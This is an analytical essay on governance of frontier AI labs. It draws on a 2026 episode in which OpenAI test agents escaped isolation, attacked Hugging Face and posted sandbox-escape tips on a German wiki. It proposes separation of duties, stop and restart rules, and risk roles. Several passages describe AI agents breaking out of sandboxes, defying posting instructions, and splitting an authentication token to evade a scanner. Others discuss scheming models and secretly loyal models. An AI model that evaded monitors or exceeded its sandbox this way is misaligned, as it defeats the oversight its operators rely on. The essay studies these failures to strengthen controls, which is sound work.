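The review is much less informative about the staff. OpenAI set the review's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the sightings in May, the company's investigation and the attack on its own infrastructure. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

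OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any other redactions important to its conclusions. METR adds that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, but that it stands by its findings.

We therefore have good independent evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but only OpenAI's account of what people knew and decided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contains no reasoning from its employees. This omission matters most for 27 June, because the on-call staff needed better information if they thought the scanning was part of the test, but a clearer right to call a halt if they saw the danger and thought they lacked the authority.

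### How much of this is hindsight?

The early warnings look more obvious to readers who know the outcome than they were at the time. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Altman disputes the state's account, and no court has yet ruled on it.

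Bonta's claim is too strong if it means that someone should have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. By Thompson's standard, though, the staff only had to foresee that something of this kind was probable. This became easier as the weeks passed, so the excuse that the risk was clear only in hindsight is reasonable for May but poor for July. In May a team had seen some odd behaviour. By 27 June responders knew that agents had got around their isolation. By 7 July the company knew that something in its test environment had taken administrator control of a server, and staff had time to think before restarting.

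Judging how the staff handled this warning requires knowing about the others. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These self-reported incidents do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If most of them ended harmlessly, an on-call engineer could easily come to regard another as routine.

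Suppose that one case in 80 leads to a serious breach. That 1.25% chance feels negligible during a night shift, but it is enough to justify a halt that does a hundredth as much harm as a breach. Individual responders could not have known the rate unless someone had been counting the cases, and OpenAI may have discovered many of the 80 only when it searched its records after July.

### The German wiki

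Other OpenAI agents had been posting since 24 May on DSEwiki, a public German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They made roughly 17,000 posts, sharing answers to timed search tasks and ways to get around their restrictions. Outside researchers found the posts in late August. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" on 5 September, the day after Reuters reported it.

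Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people told them that some investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance from others at the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that claims its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

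The denial covers only the lawyers, but Reuters also reported resistance from others. The two accounts of the lawyers conflict, though a lawyer who advised keeping an inquiry narrow might not see that as discouraging it. OpenAI's technical report describes outside counsel as a key partner in the response to Hugging Face. This confirms that lawyers were closely involved, but it isn't evidence that they obstructed anyone.

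Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, makes the stronger claim that executives pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters article describes secrecy and resistance to a wider inquiry but does not report such pressure.

Someone at OpenAI may have known much earlier. SiliconANGLE reports that addresses on the company's San Francisco network first visited the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and that the agents' posts stopped the next day. An earlier SiliconANGLE article placed the employees' visits after the activity had ended. If the June date is right, someone at the company had seen agents using a public message board six days before the on-call staff advised letting ExploitGym continue, and 16 days before the restart.

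The visits do not show who the person was, what they understood or whether they told anyone. The timing suggests that someone at OpenAI stopped the agents, but the wiki's moderator had also been deleting their pages, and the run may have finished.

OpenAI said it had classed the wiki posts as misalignment and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. It handled the attack through its usual incident process and announced it a day after making the connection. It regarded the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research publications. The distinction is defensible if the test is how much damage the agents did. Anyone may edit a wiki, and OpenAI disputes an outside expert's view that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking.

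But the posts also included methods for escaping a sandbox and disguising blocked requests. The security staff would have wanted to know about these in June, even if the wiki had suffered little harm. A company that classifies events only by the damage done will send such warnings to the wrong team.

The classification also removed the duty to tell outsiders. Executives had the right to disclose the incident and could have done so in a short post, but OpenAI's practice did not require anyone to explain the delay. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had stayed silent.

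Whether a legal deadline applies can depend on the same choice of category. Nolan reports that the EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Someone who classifies an event as a research matter may therefore also be deciding, perhaps without a lawyer's advice, that no deadline applies. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but did not confirm when.

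### Tests at Anthropic and Meta

An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports.

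Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company disclosed this on 30 July, about three months after the earliest breach. Either nobody noticed that breach in the meantime, or someone did and the public did not hear of it.

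Responsibility is easier to assign for a misconfigured test than for a flaw nobody knew about, because someone chose the settings and someone could have checked the environment for ways out before running the model. The person who set up the environment was responsible for containing the model. Whoever allowed the test to start without an independent check should be accountable for the result.

If a contractor runs the test, these two people may work for different companies, and each may assume the other has checked the network's settings. Calling the test "misconfigured" explains the technical fault but not which of them should have looked for it.

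The developer is the better choice for that duty, even when the contractor has to do the checking. The developer can refuse to supply the model until the contractor has shown that the network is closed. A contractor that insists on more time for checks risks losing a customer.

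## Dividing control over the most powerful models

Separation of duties means dividing a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch an honest mistake. For example, a developer might withhold its model until a contractor has shown that the network is closed.

### Six powers over a model

Once a company has trained a model, its staff can do six things that affect how dangerous it is:

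- change its training;
- remove its safeguards, such as its refusals or the filters around it;
- approve it for use inside the company;
- grant particular people or AI agents access to it;
- read the logs of what they do with it;
- halt it.

Some of these powers become much more dangerous when one unit holds two of them.

| If one unit can | it could |
|---|---|
| change training and approve internal use | pass its own faulty model |
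| remove safeguards and grant access | give an unrestricted model to anyone it likes |
| remove safeguards and control the logs | use an unrestricted model and hide the record |
| grant access and control the logs | hide misuse by people it favours |
| change training and control the logs | hide the effects of a change it made |

Several units can safely read the same logs. The danger arises when a unit is the only reader or can delete entries.

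A company could avoid all five combinations with three units. Research would train the model and adjust its safeguards, a second unit would approve internal use and grant access, and a third would keep the logs. Any of the three units could halt the model. Research would handle both training and safeguards because the two are hard to separate. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's refusals, and researchers fine-tune models routinely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes this as an unsolved problem for restricting access to models that lack safeguards.

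AI agents can undo the division of control if they work for two units at once. If research lets an agent edit training data and security lets the same agent clean up old logs, the agent has a combination of powers that no employee has. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. This would achieve little unless each team's agents also have separate permissions.

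Dividing control slows research because people have to wait for one another, so it makes little sense for a small model that sorts support tickets. The case for it is that staff could otherwise use a company's most capable models internally without a proper check, and a few insiders could use or shape those models for their own ends.

### Internal use without a check

A model used inside a company often has fewer restrictions than the version customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, connect it to other models, or let it edit code and launch training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers aren't there to notice if something goes wrong. The model may also help build its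 successors, so a fault in it can affect products the company releases much later.

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In one, a company assigns AI research, or even safety research, to a model without knowing that it is "scheming", or covertly pursuing its own aims. The model then gains resources and influence over later models while its supervisors think it is doing its job. In the other, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company becomes extremely powerful before anyone outside realises.

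Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before internal use and give employees different levels of access according to need. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal deployment and enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. Companies would also describe their internal systems to cleared staff and government agencies, and work with governments to plan for emergencies. They drew partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which also limit who may handle a substance inside an organisation.

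The events of 2026 only partly support the first worry, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, which is very different from a hidden plan to influence future models. A model with such a plan would have a reason to behave well during a test for scheming, so a company can't rely on the test alone.

The proposed oversight team can hide its own mistakes if the same people approve deployments, grant access and are the only ones who read the logs. The company should let another unit read the logs too, and have the oversight board hear from both.

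It is also hard to say when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can gradually go from an experiment to something the company depends on, as staff train it further on the company's own code, connect it to more tools and make variants for different jobs. By March it may be far more capable than the version someone assessed in January, even though each change looked minor.

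Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of trigger for a new assessment. A functional trigger depends on how the model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This kind of trigger targets the risk well, but regulators have to trust the company's description of that use. A mechanical trigger, such as a limit on the total computing power used to run the model, is easier to verify but may apply to harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

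Both triggers come from work on regulation, but a company can also use them internally and require a new approval when either one applies. The mechanical limit is useful even if everyone is honest, because it catches models whose users never thought to ask for approval.

### Insiders who want a model for themselves

The Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Much of it is about governments and armies, but two of the dangers it describes could start inside an AI company.

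One risk is that a chief executive gains exclusive access to the most powerful models. She might demand an unrestricted model without monitoring, saying that monitoring slows her down or creates legal risk, and her employees would find it hard to refuse. As AI takes over research, fewer employees would need access to the best models, so she could become one of the few people who know what they can do.

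The second is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users while working for a particular person. If that model does the company's research, it can build the same loyalty into its successors, one of which could eventually run something important, such as a weapons system.

In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. AI systems could already learn to deceive users about their intentions, but their deception was basic and easy to discover. Since then, the work has come to depend less on people who might talk, as AI has taken over more of the research at companies such as Anthropic. People still supervise that research, but fewer of them see each step.

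Forethought recommends several protections:

- requiring more than one person's permission to use a model without safeguards, or allowing such use only through an interface that logs it;
- dividing development among teams and having several people review all the code;
- taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training;
- giving auditors the training data and access to the model's internals, so that they can look for hidden aims;
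- asking a team of testers to try to obtain an unrestricted model and to insert a secret loyalty.

A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model's weights, and any change to the weights will almost certainly change it. Staff can store copies of the fingerprint in several places and use them later to check that nobody has tampered with the model. This check can't detect a loyalty that someone inserted during training, because the fingerprint will match the corrupted model, so code review and audits have to catch it.

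These protections need to bind the chief executive as well. A rule requiring two signatures is weak if one signatory can dismiss the other. A technical lock that needs two people's keys is stronger, though someone still has to administer it. A company could require board approval to change the lock or remove a keyholder, so that an executive who wants to get around it has to explain her reasons to people who don't work for her.

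Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that they become harder to remove once they are established and take few resources to run, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This last claim is plausible but hard to test.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a probability of around 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to add the risks from companies and from the government. He thought company leaders were likely to use AI to increase their influence a little, but was less sure that one would do something as extreme as inserting a secret loyalty, or that the loyalty would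 survive until it reached the armed forces. A plotter would also have to trust that the model was not secretly pursuing aims of its own.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected to a related proposal that AI systems should be loyal to the law rather than to any individual. He pointed out that the United States exists because some people broke British law, so AI that always enforced today's laws might prevent good changes as well as coups. Davidson accepted that even a careful version might lock in too much. The objection has less force against separation of duties, because two units that must both approve a change to a model's training can still approve an unusual one.

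Another objection is that spreading access to dangerous models makes theft and misuse more likely. Forethought agrees that some capabilities should not be public, and suggests giving monitored access to a limited number of employees, auditors and officials. As with other secrets, giving a few overseers access adds little risk compared with giving it to the whole company.

Most of these measures are worthwhile even if a company doesn't accept Davidson's 10% estimate. Requiring two people to unlock an unrestricted model also stops an employee from selling access to it or an engineer from exposing it by accident, and both seem much more likely than a coup.

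### How many units should have to agree

Dividing powers does not settle how many people must agree before something happens. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining judgements that are sometimes wrong. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two reviewers both accept it. In a "polyarchy", either reviewer can accept it, so a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other accepts it. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability p, independently of the other, the project goes ahead with probability p² in the hierarchy and p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), in the polyarchy.

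Suppose each reviewer of internal deployment plans at an AI company passes 20% of unsafe plans and blocks 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that 5 plans in 100 are unsafe and that each safe plan adds 1 unit of value if it goes ahead. The last two columns show the total value of 100 plans when each unsafe plan that goes ahead subtracts 10 or 100 units.

| Who must approve | Unsafe plans passed | Safe plans passed | Value if unsafe plans cost 10 | Value if unsafe plans cost 100 |
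|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 80% | 66 | −24 |
| Either of two | 36% | 96% | 73 | −89 |
| Both of two | 4% | 64% | 59 | 41 |
| Two of three | 10% | 90% | 80 | 33 |

With two reviewers, the choice between requiring one approval and requiring both matters only when they disagree, which happens with 32% of plans. Requiring one is better here if an unsafe plan does less than 19 times as much harm as a safe plan does good, and requiring both is better if it does more. The ratio of harm to good is probably below 19 for letting a model summarise meeting notes and probably well above 19 for letting it rewrite the code that trains its successor.

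Requiring approval from two out of three reviewers leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer, but it takes more of the reviewers' time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines this trade-off and works out the best size for a committee and how much agreement to require. In the example, requiring approval from both of two reviewers becomes better than two out of three once an unsafe plan causes a loss of more than about 76 units.

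These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both simply follow the same evaluation report, they are wrong about the same plans, and requiring both approvals still passes 20% of unsafe plans, the same as one reviewer. If they follow the shared report half the time and judge independently the other half, they pass 12%, which loses half the benefit of the second reviewer. The second reviewer needs her own evidence, such as the original transcripts or a test that she chose herself, rather than just a different job title.

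Reviewers may also be less strict when they know someone else will check. Sagan called a version of this social shirking, but Sah and Stiglitz show that it can be sensible. In their model, the best standard for each reviewer is lower when both must approve than when either can approve alone, because a mistaken approval still has to get past a second person. Suppose each reviewer relaxes enough to pass 30% of unsafe plans and 88% of safe ones. Together they pass 9% of unsafe plans and 77% of safe ones, which is still much safer than one strict reviewer. But if each passes more than about 45% of unsafe plans, the pair is more dangerous than one strict reviewer. A company can find out which case it is in by recording each reviewer's verdict before she sees the other's.

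### Any unit can stop, several must agree to restart

Requiring two reviewers to both approve a plan is the same as letting either one veto it, which Sah and Stiglitz prove for the case where coordination costs nothing. So "any unit may stop the model" and "every unit must agree to run it" are the same rule, as long as every unit says yes or no.

Approval requirements and vetoes have different effects when someone doesn't respond. A plan waiting for approval doesn't start while a reviewer is asleep, but a run already under way continues. A veto also works only if the unit that rejects something tells the others before they go ahead. A company should therefore both require several approvals before a dangerous activity starts and let any one unit stop it afterwards.

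Suppose three units watch an evaluation every night. Each, judging independently, would stop it on 80% of dangerous nights and 2% of safe ones. If any unit can act alone, the units stop the evaluation on 99.2% of dangerous nights, compared with 89.6% if two must agree. But letting any unit act alone also causes about 21 false stops a year, compared with fewer than one if two must agree. If one night a year is dangerous, letting any unit act alone is better than requiring two to agree when a breach would be worse than losing about 220 nights of evaluation.

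For a harmless test in a well-sealed sandbox, a company could reasonably require two units to agree. But a serious breach interrupts more than one run. If it forces the company to pause 20 runs for two weeks, the company loses 280 nights of runs, in addition to any harm to outsiders.

Restarting a model calls for more caution than starting one, because someone has already had a reason to stop it. If 20% of proposed restarts are unsafe, compared with 5% of ordinary plans, requiring both reviewers to approve a restart is better when an unsafe restart would do more than 4 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. The threshold for ordinary plans is 19 times.

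When OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, the two approvers could have been a security engineer, to judge the server repairs, and someone who studied agents' behaviour, to judge whether the agents would look for another way out. Each would have needed access to the logs. If they had read only a summary of the repairs, both would probably have approved the restart.

Requiring two reviewers to approve a restart causes delay. If each independently blocks 20% of safe restarts by mistake, together they block 36%. In the example, they would refuse the first restart request after about 8 of the 21 false stops a year. Staff who have waited days for permission may hesitate before stopping the next run. The company can reduce the delay by having two reviewers available on every shift and letting them clear simple cases, such as a known fault in a monitor, without a meeting.

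A unit could also misuse the right to stop things, perhaps to hold up a rival team. Asking it to record a reason and counting how often each unit stops something wrongly should discourage this. More importantly, the right should cover only the model, not the controls around it, such as monitors, logs and audits. Switching off one of these controls should need at least as much agreement as restarting the model.

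### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company withdrew a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model did things the company's tests had not caught.

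In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's rules were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

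In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Its output stated openly that the purpose was to get around the scanner. A control that checked actions one at a time could accept each step.

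OpenAI paused internal deployment. It made new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, whereas earlier controls had checked single actions. OpenAI also let users see more of what the model was doing. Staff then replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

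This is a good example of one half of the rule, because the company stopped and fixed the problem before restarting. It is less clear who had to agree, because OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who ordered the pause or who approved the restart. If the team that built the new monitor also decided it was good enough, that team was checking its own work.

The replay is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI designed the safeguards around known incidents and then tested them on known incidents. One of the supposedly minor failures was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

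OpenAI also lets users resume paused sessions. When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue if she decides that the alarm was false. She knows the task best, and OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative, so there were presumably many false alarms. But she also wants the task finished, so she may dismiss real alarms. One compromise would let her dismiss minor alarms alone, with another unit reviewing a sample later, but require a second person's approval when the monitor detects a possible attempt to leave the sandbox or use someone else's password.

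OpenAI says it has continued tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Tuning can improve a monitor but can also weaken it, so the teams that the monitor interrupts should not control its settings.

The account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI's responders linked the Hugging Face attack to the company's agents. The account's reassurance seems to cover only employees' use of the model, but the attack came from an evaluation. Rules for internal deployment therefore leave out some of the most dangerous work unless a company also applies them to research and testing.

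### What California makes companies report

In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law later that year, in September, instead defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate clauses.

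According to Kwon and Casper, a large frontier developer has to:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the state a confidential summary of these internal risks every quarter;
- say in incident reports whether internal use was involved.

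Under California's law, a developer must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical clauses on internal use, but it sets a general limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also provides for a register of developers, which California lacks.

These duties should make companies decide things they might otherwise leave vague, because someone has to write the framework and someone has to know enough about internal models to write the summary. The framework is public, so outsiders can also compare how developers say they handle internal use. But the public reports on individual models are still tied to external release.

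Kwon and Casper mainly criticize the law for not defining "extensively." The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company depends on the model. A company that never decides its use is extensive might never carry out the review. The company should therefore set its own threshold in advance, and the unit that wants to use the model should not interpret that threshold.

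The state also receives summaries without the underlying test results, and cannot independently check them. A summary can be wrong even if nobody is lying. For example, OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the model when they first reported on their shutdown in July 2026, so a summary based on that report would have left it out.

Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could ask for the evaluation data and methods behind each summary, require continuous logs of changes to internal models, and make executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent them. They note that detailed reports contain trade secrets that could leak, that the state would need experts to read the reports, and that penalties work only if someone detects the violation.

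Liability for knowing misrepresentation gives an executive another reason not to ask questions. A company can limit this problem by requiring the unit that keeps the logs to draft the summary and send it to the executive and the board at the same time. The executive can then correct the draft but can't claim that nobody told her what was in it.

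## Named owners and the three lines of risk work

A company can divide control over an AI model among several units and still have risks that nobody manages. Banks, airlines and other firms try to prevent this with the three lines model, in which managers are responsible for the risks their own work creates and two other groups check on them.

### How the model finds uncovered risks

Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, set out how an AI company could adopt the model.

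The first line takes the risks and has to manage them. In an AI company it includes the research team that trains a model and the product team that sells it. The researcher in charge of a project is responsible for its risks. Above that researcher are managers with broader responsibilities, and at the top is an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between two executives because that dilutes responsibility.

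The second line helps the first line manage risks, but also monitors and challenges it. A risk management team led by a chief risk officer would do this. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only give advice, but to the first if they must make sure the company complies with the law.

The third line is a team of internal auditors, independent of management, who tell the board whether the managers and the risk team are doing their jobs.

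Schuett's reasons for uncovered risks resemble the causes of accountability gaps, though he adds a lack of expertise or time. The three lines model should expose uncovered risks in two ways. To assign each risk to the people closest to it, a company has to go through its risks and name someone for each. The auditors then examine the whole arrangement, including anything the company forgot.

Suppose a company's risk list assigns theft of the weights to the head of security and misuse by customers to the head of product, but omits the risk that agents in training will cooperate to escape. Checking that every listed risk has an owner will not reveal the omission, but an auditor who compares the list with the past year's incidents might find some that match no listed risk.

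Schuett considers the objection that such gaps are rare or minor. He replies that a public database of AI incidents contains several moderate or severe cases, and that gaps probably contributed to some of them, though he had no data to show this. The incidents of 2026 are somewhat better evidence for his view, since OpenAI has never named the person who approved restarting its cyber evaluations on 7 July. He also accepts that the three lines model cannot replace able people who are willing to look for gaps.

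### A risk team without power

The three lines model became popular in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. By 2021, 88% of 415 chief audit executives surveyed in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations had adopted it. In 2023 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had done so, although the technology companies had internal auditors.

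The popularity of the three lines model is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked the practices of the first two lines to better financial performance. This gives people outside a company little reassurance, because the company can also improve its finances by exposing them to risk.

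Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. Banks have historically rewarded managers more for making profits than for reducing risks, and naming a manager as a risk owner does not change that incentive. Risk teams often work so closely with managers that they come to share the managers' appetite for risk. They may also lack the skill to challenge technical work, or fail to realise that they see only what managers choose to show them.

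AI companies would find it hard to make a risk team both skilled and independent, because the people best able to challenge a research team are usually other researchers. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises that companies generally not give it to them. A company that follows this advice needs to hire people who understand frontier models but don't want to build them, since a risk team without that understanding will be easy to fool even if it is independent.

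The lines also overlap in practice. A safety engineer who designs a filter is doing first-line work, so she is not an independent judge of that filter, even if her department is called the second line. OpenAI's merger of safety and research raises the same problem.

Even a skilled and independent risk team can only monitor and challenge managers, who still make the decisions. In Schuett's version, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so her influence depends on whether the directors listen and act in time. That may be enough for a release planned months ahead, but it is little help with a test that starts the same day.

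The most serious complaint is that the model creates false assurance. Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya's summary: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Like Sagan's guards, managers may rely on the risk team, and the risk team may rely on the auditors.

Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks they concern how companies apply the model. He expects the model's effect to depend mainly on the details, so he wants companies to ask how to implement it well. He argues that a company facing catastrophic risks should prefer duplicate coverage to a gap. He is less keen on proposals to add a fourth or fifth line, which others have criticised as overcomplicated.

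His reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because a defender can always blame poor implementation when a bank with three lines fails. Schuett himself treats past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it. It is safest to regard the model as a way to find out who is supposed to do what, not whether they do it well or whether anyone listens to them.

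### Four roles in the EU's code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI published in July 2025, contains a similar scheme. Independent experts drafted it for the developers of the most advanced models and expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define four responsibilities:

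- **Oversight.** A board committee, or an independent council, supervises how the company assesses and reduces risks.
- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or product development manage the risks from the company's models, including the response to serious incidents. They assign parts of this work to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps to manage the risks, checks how well this is going and conducts risk assessments.
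- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or an independent council whether the company's arrangements are adequate.

A company that assigns the roles in this way, as appropriate to its risks, can presume it has met this part of the commitment. Smaller companies have lighter duties, and one director can take on the oversight, for example.

The Code sets a strict independence rule only for the executive responsible for support and monitoring, who must not also be responsible for core business activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development. Amelia Glaese, whose title at OpenAI covers both research and safety, might therefore not qualify, though OpenAI could give the role to someone else. The owners are supposed to run those activities, because they can change them. For assurance, the Code calls for an internal audit function "or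 equivalent", so a company has some room to decide how independent its checkers are.

Signatories also promise to give everyone in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk officer without enough of it to repeat an evaluation has to trust the research team's results. However, the Code sets no minimum for any of these resources.

Commitment 8 deals best with two of the four conditions for an accountable owner, information and means. It also requires risk owners to explain themselves to others, though it does not specify any consequences for them. It is weakest on decision rights. The executive who monitors a risk has no right to stop a test or a release, and the commitment has no rule for resolving a disagreement between her and the risk owner. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the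 commitment does not specify whose judgement counts.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

### Loss of control during a test

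Loss of control is a useful risk for testing the four roles, because several departments have reason to think another department is responsible for it. OpenAI's governance framework defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework sorts models into three tiers, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. A model in the second tier can reliably evade a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

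Suppose that an AI company wants to run a hacking test on such a model with its refusals removed. It could assign the roles like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research, and below her the manager of the test | Approve the test, keep the model contained and lead the response if it escapes | The right and the means to stop the test on any shift |
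| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Check the sandbox and the model's past behaviour; challenge the plan | Original logs, technical staff and computing power for her own tests |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Check a sample of tests to see whether the others did their jobs | Access to both teams' records and a direct line to the board |
| Oversight | Board's risk committee | Ask whether the arrangement works and require changes | Separate reports from the other three |

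The Code includes risk assessments under support and monitoring. Testing a model is a way to assess risk, so a company could reasonably put the chief risk officer in charge of it. But a hacking test on an unrestricted model is also one of the most dangerous things the company does. If the risk officer's staff run the test, they create a risk that they are supposed to monitor. In the table, research runs the test, which avoids this problem. The risk officer could still choose what to test for. If she insists on running the test herself, someone outside her team should check the containment.

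These roles would have made it clearer who should have acted at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The team that saw odd messages in May would have known whom to tell. On 27 June the on-call staff could have told the test's manager that agents had got around their isolation, and she would have had to decide whether to continue. On 7 July the head of research would have had to approve the restart, after the chief risk officer had examined the agents' behaviour as well as the repaired server.

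The roles would not have guaranteed a better decision. The test's manager might have thought the scanning was part of the test, as the on-call staff may have. If the chief risk officer had objected to the restart, the head of research could have gone ahead anyway. The company would still need the rule that either of them can stop the test and both must agree to restart it.

The risk owner also needs to hear of an escape quickly for legal reasons. Under the Code, a developer normally has five days to send its first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the manager of the test knows but the head of research doesn't, the five days may pass before anyone with authority has read the logs.

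### Who may overrule a safety recommendation

Developers describe their arrangements in published safety frameworks. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares several developers' rules with the EU's code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares more companies, including Microsoft. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's framework of May 2026.

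| Developer and date of its rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | What is left unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Whether leaders must tell the committee when they reject advice |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Internal teams, with some outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who prevails if the two deciders disagree |
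| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named | Which body this is and who can overrule it |
| Meta (July 2025) | Research and product teams, sometimes with a wider review group | A leadership team | Not named | Who is on the leadership team |
| Microsoft (2025) | No clear advisory body | Senior executives with delegated authority | Existing corporate governance, including internal audit | Who can challenge the executives |
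| xAI (August 2025) | No body named | Not defined | No body named | Whether anyone has to approve a release |

OpenAI has given the clearest answer on who may overrule a safety recommendation. Its leadership can, but the board can reverse the decision. The board's role may be stronger than the *Preparedness Framework* suggests. According to *Not For Private Gain*, the Safety and Security Committee "supposedly has an effective approval right", including over the release of models. If so, a launch would need the committee's consent. OpenAI could settle this by briefly stating whether that consent is required.

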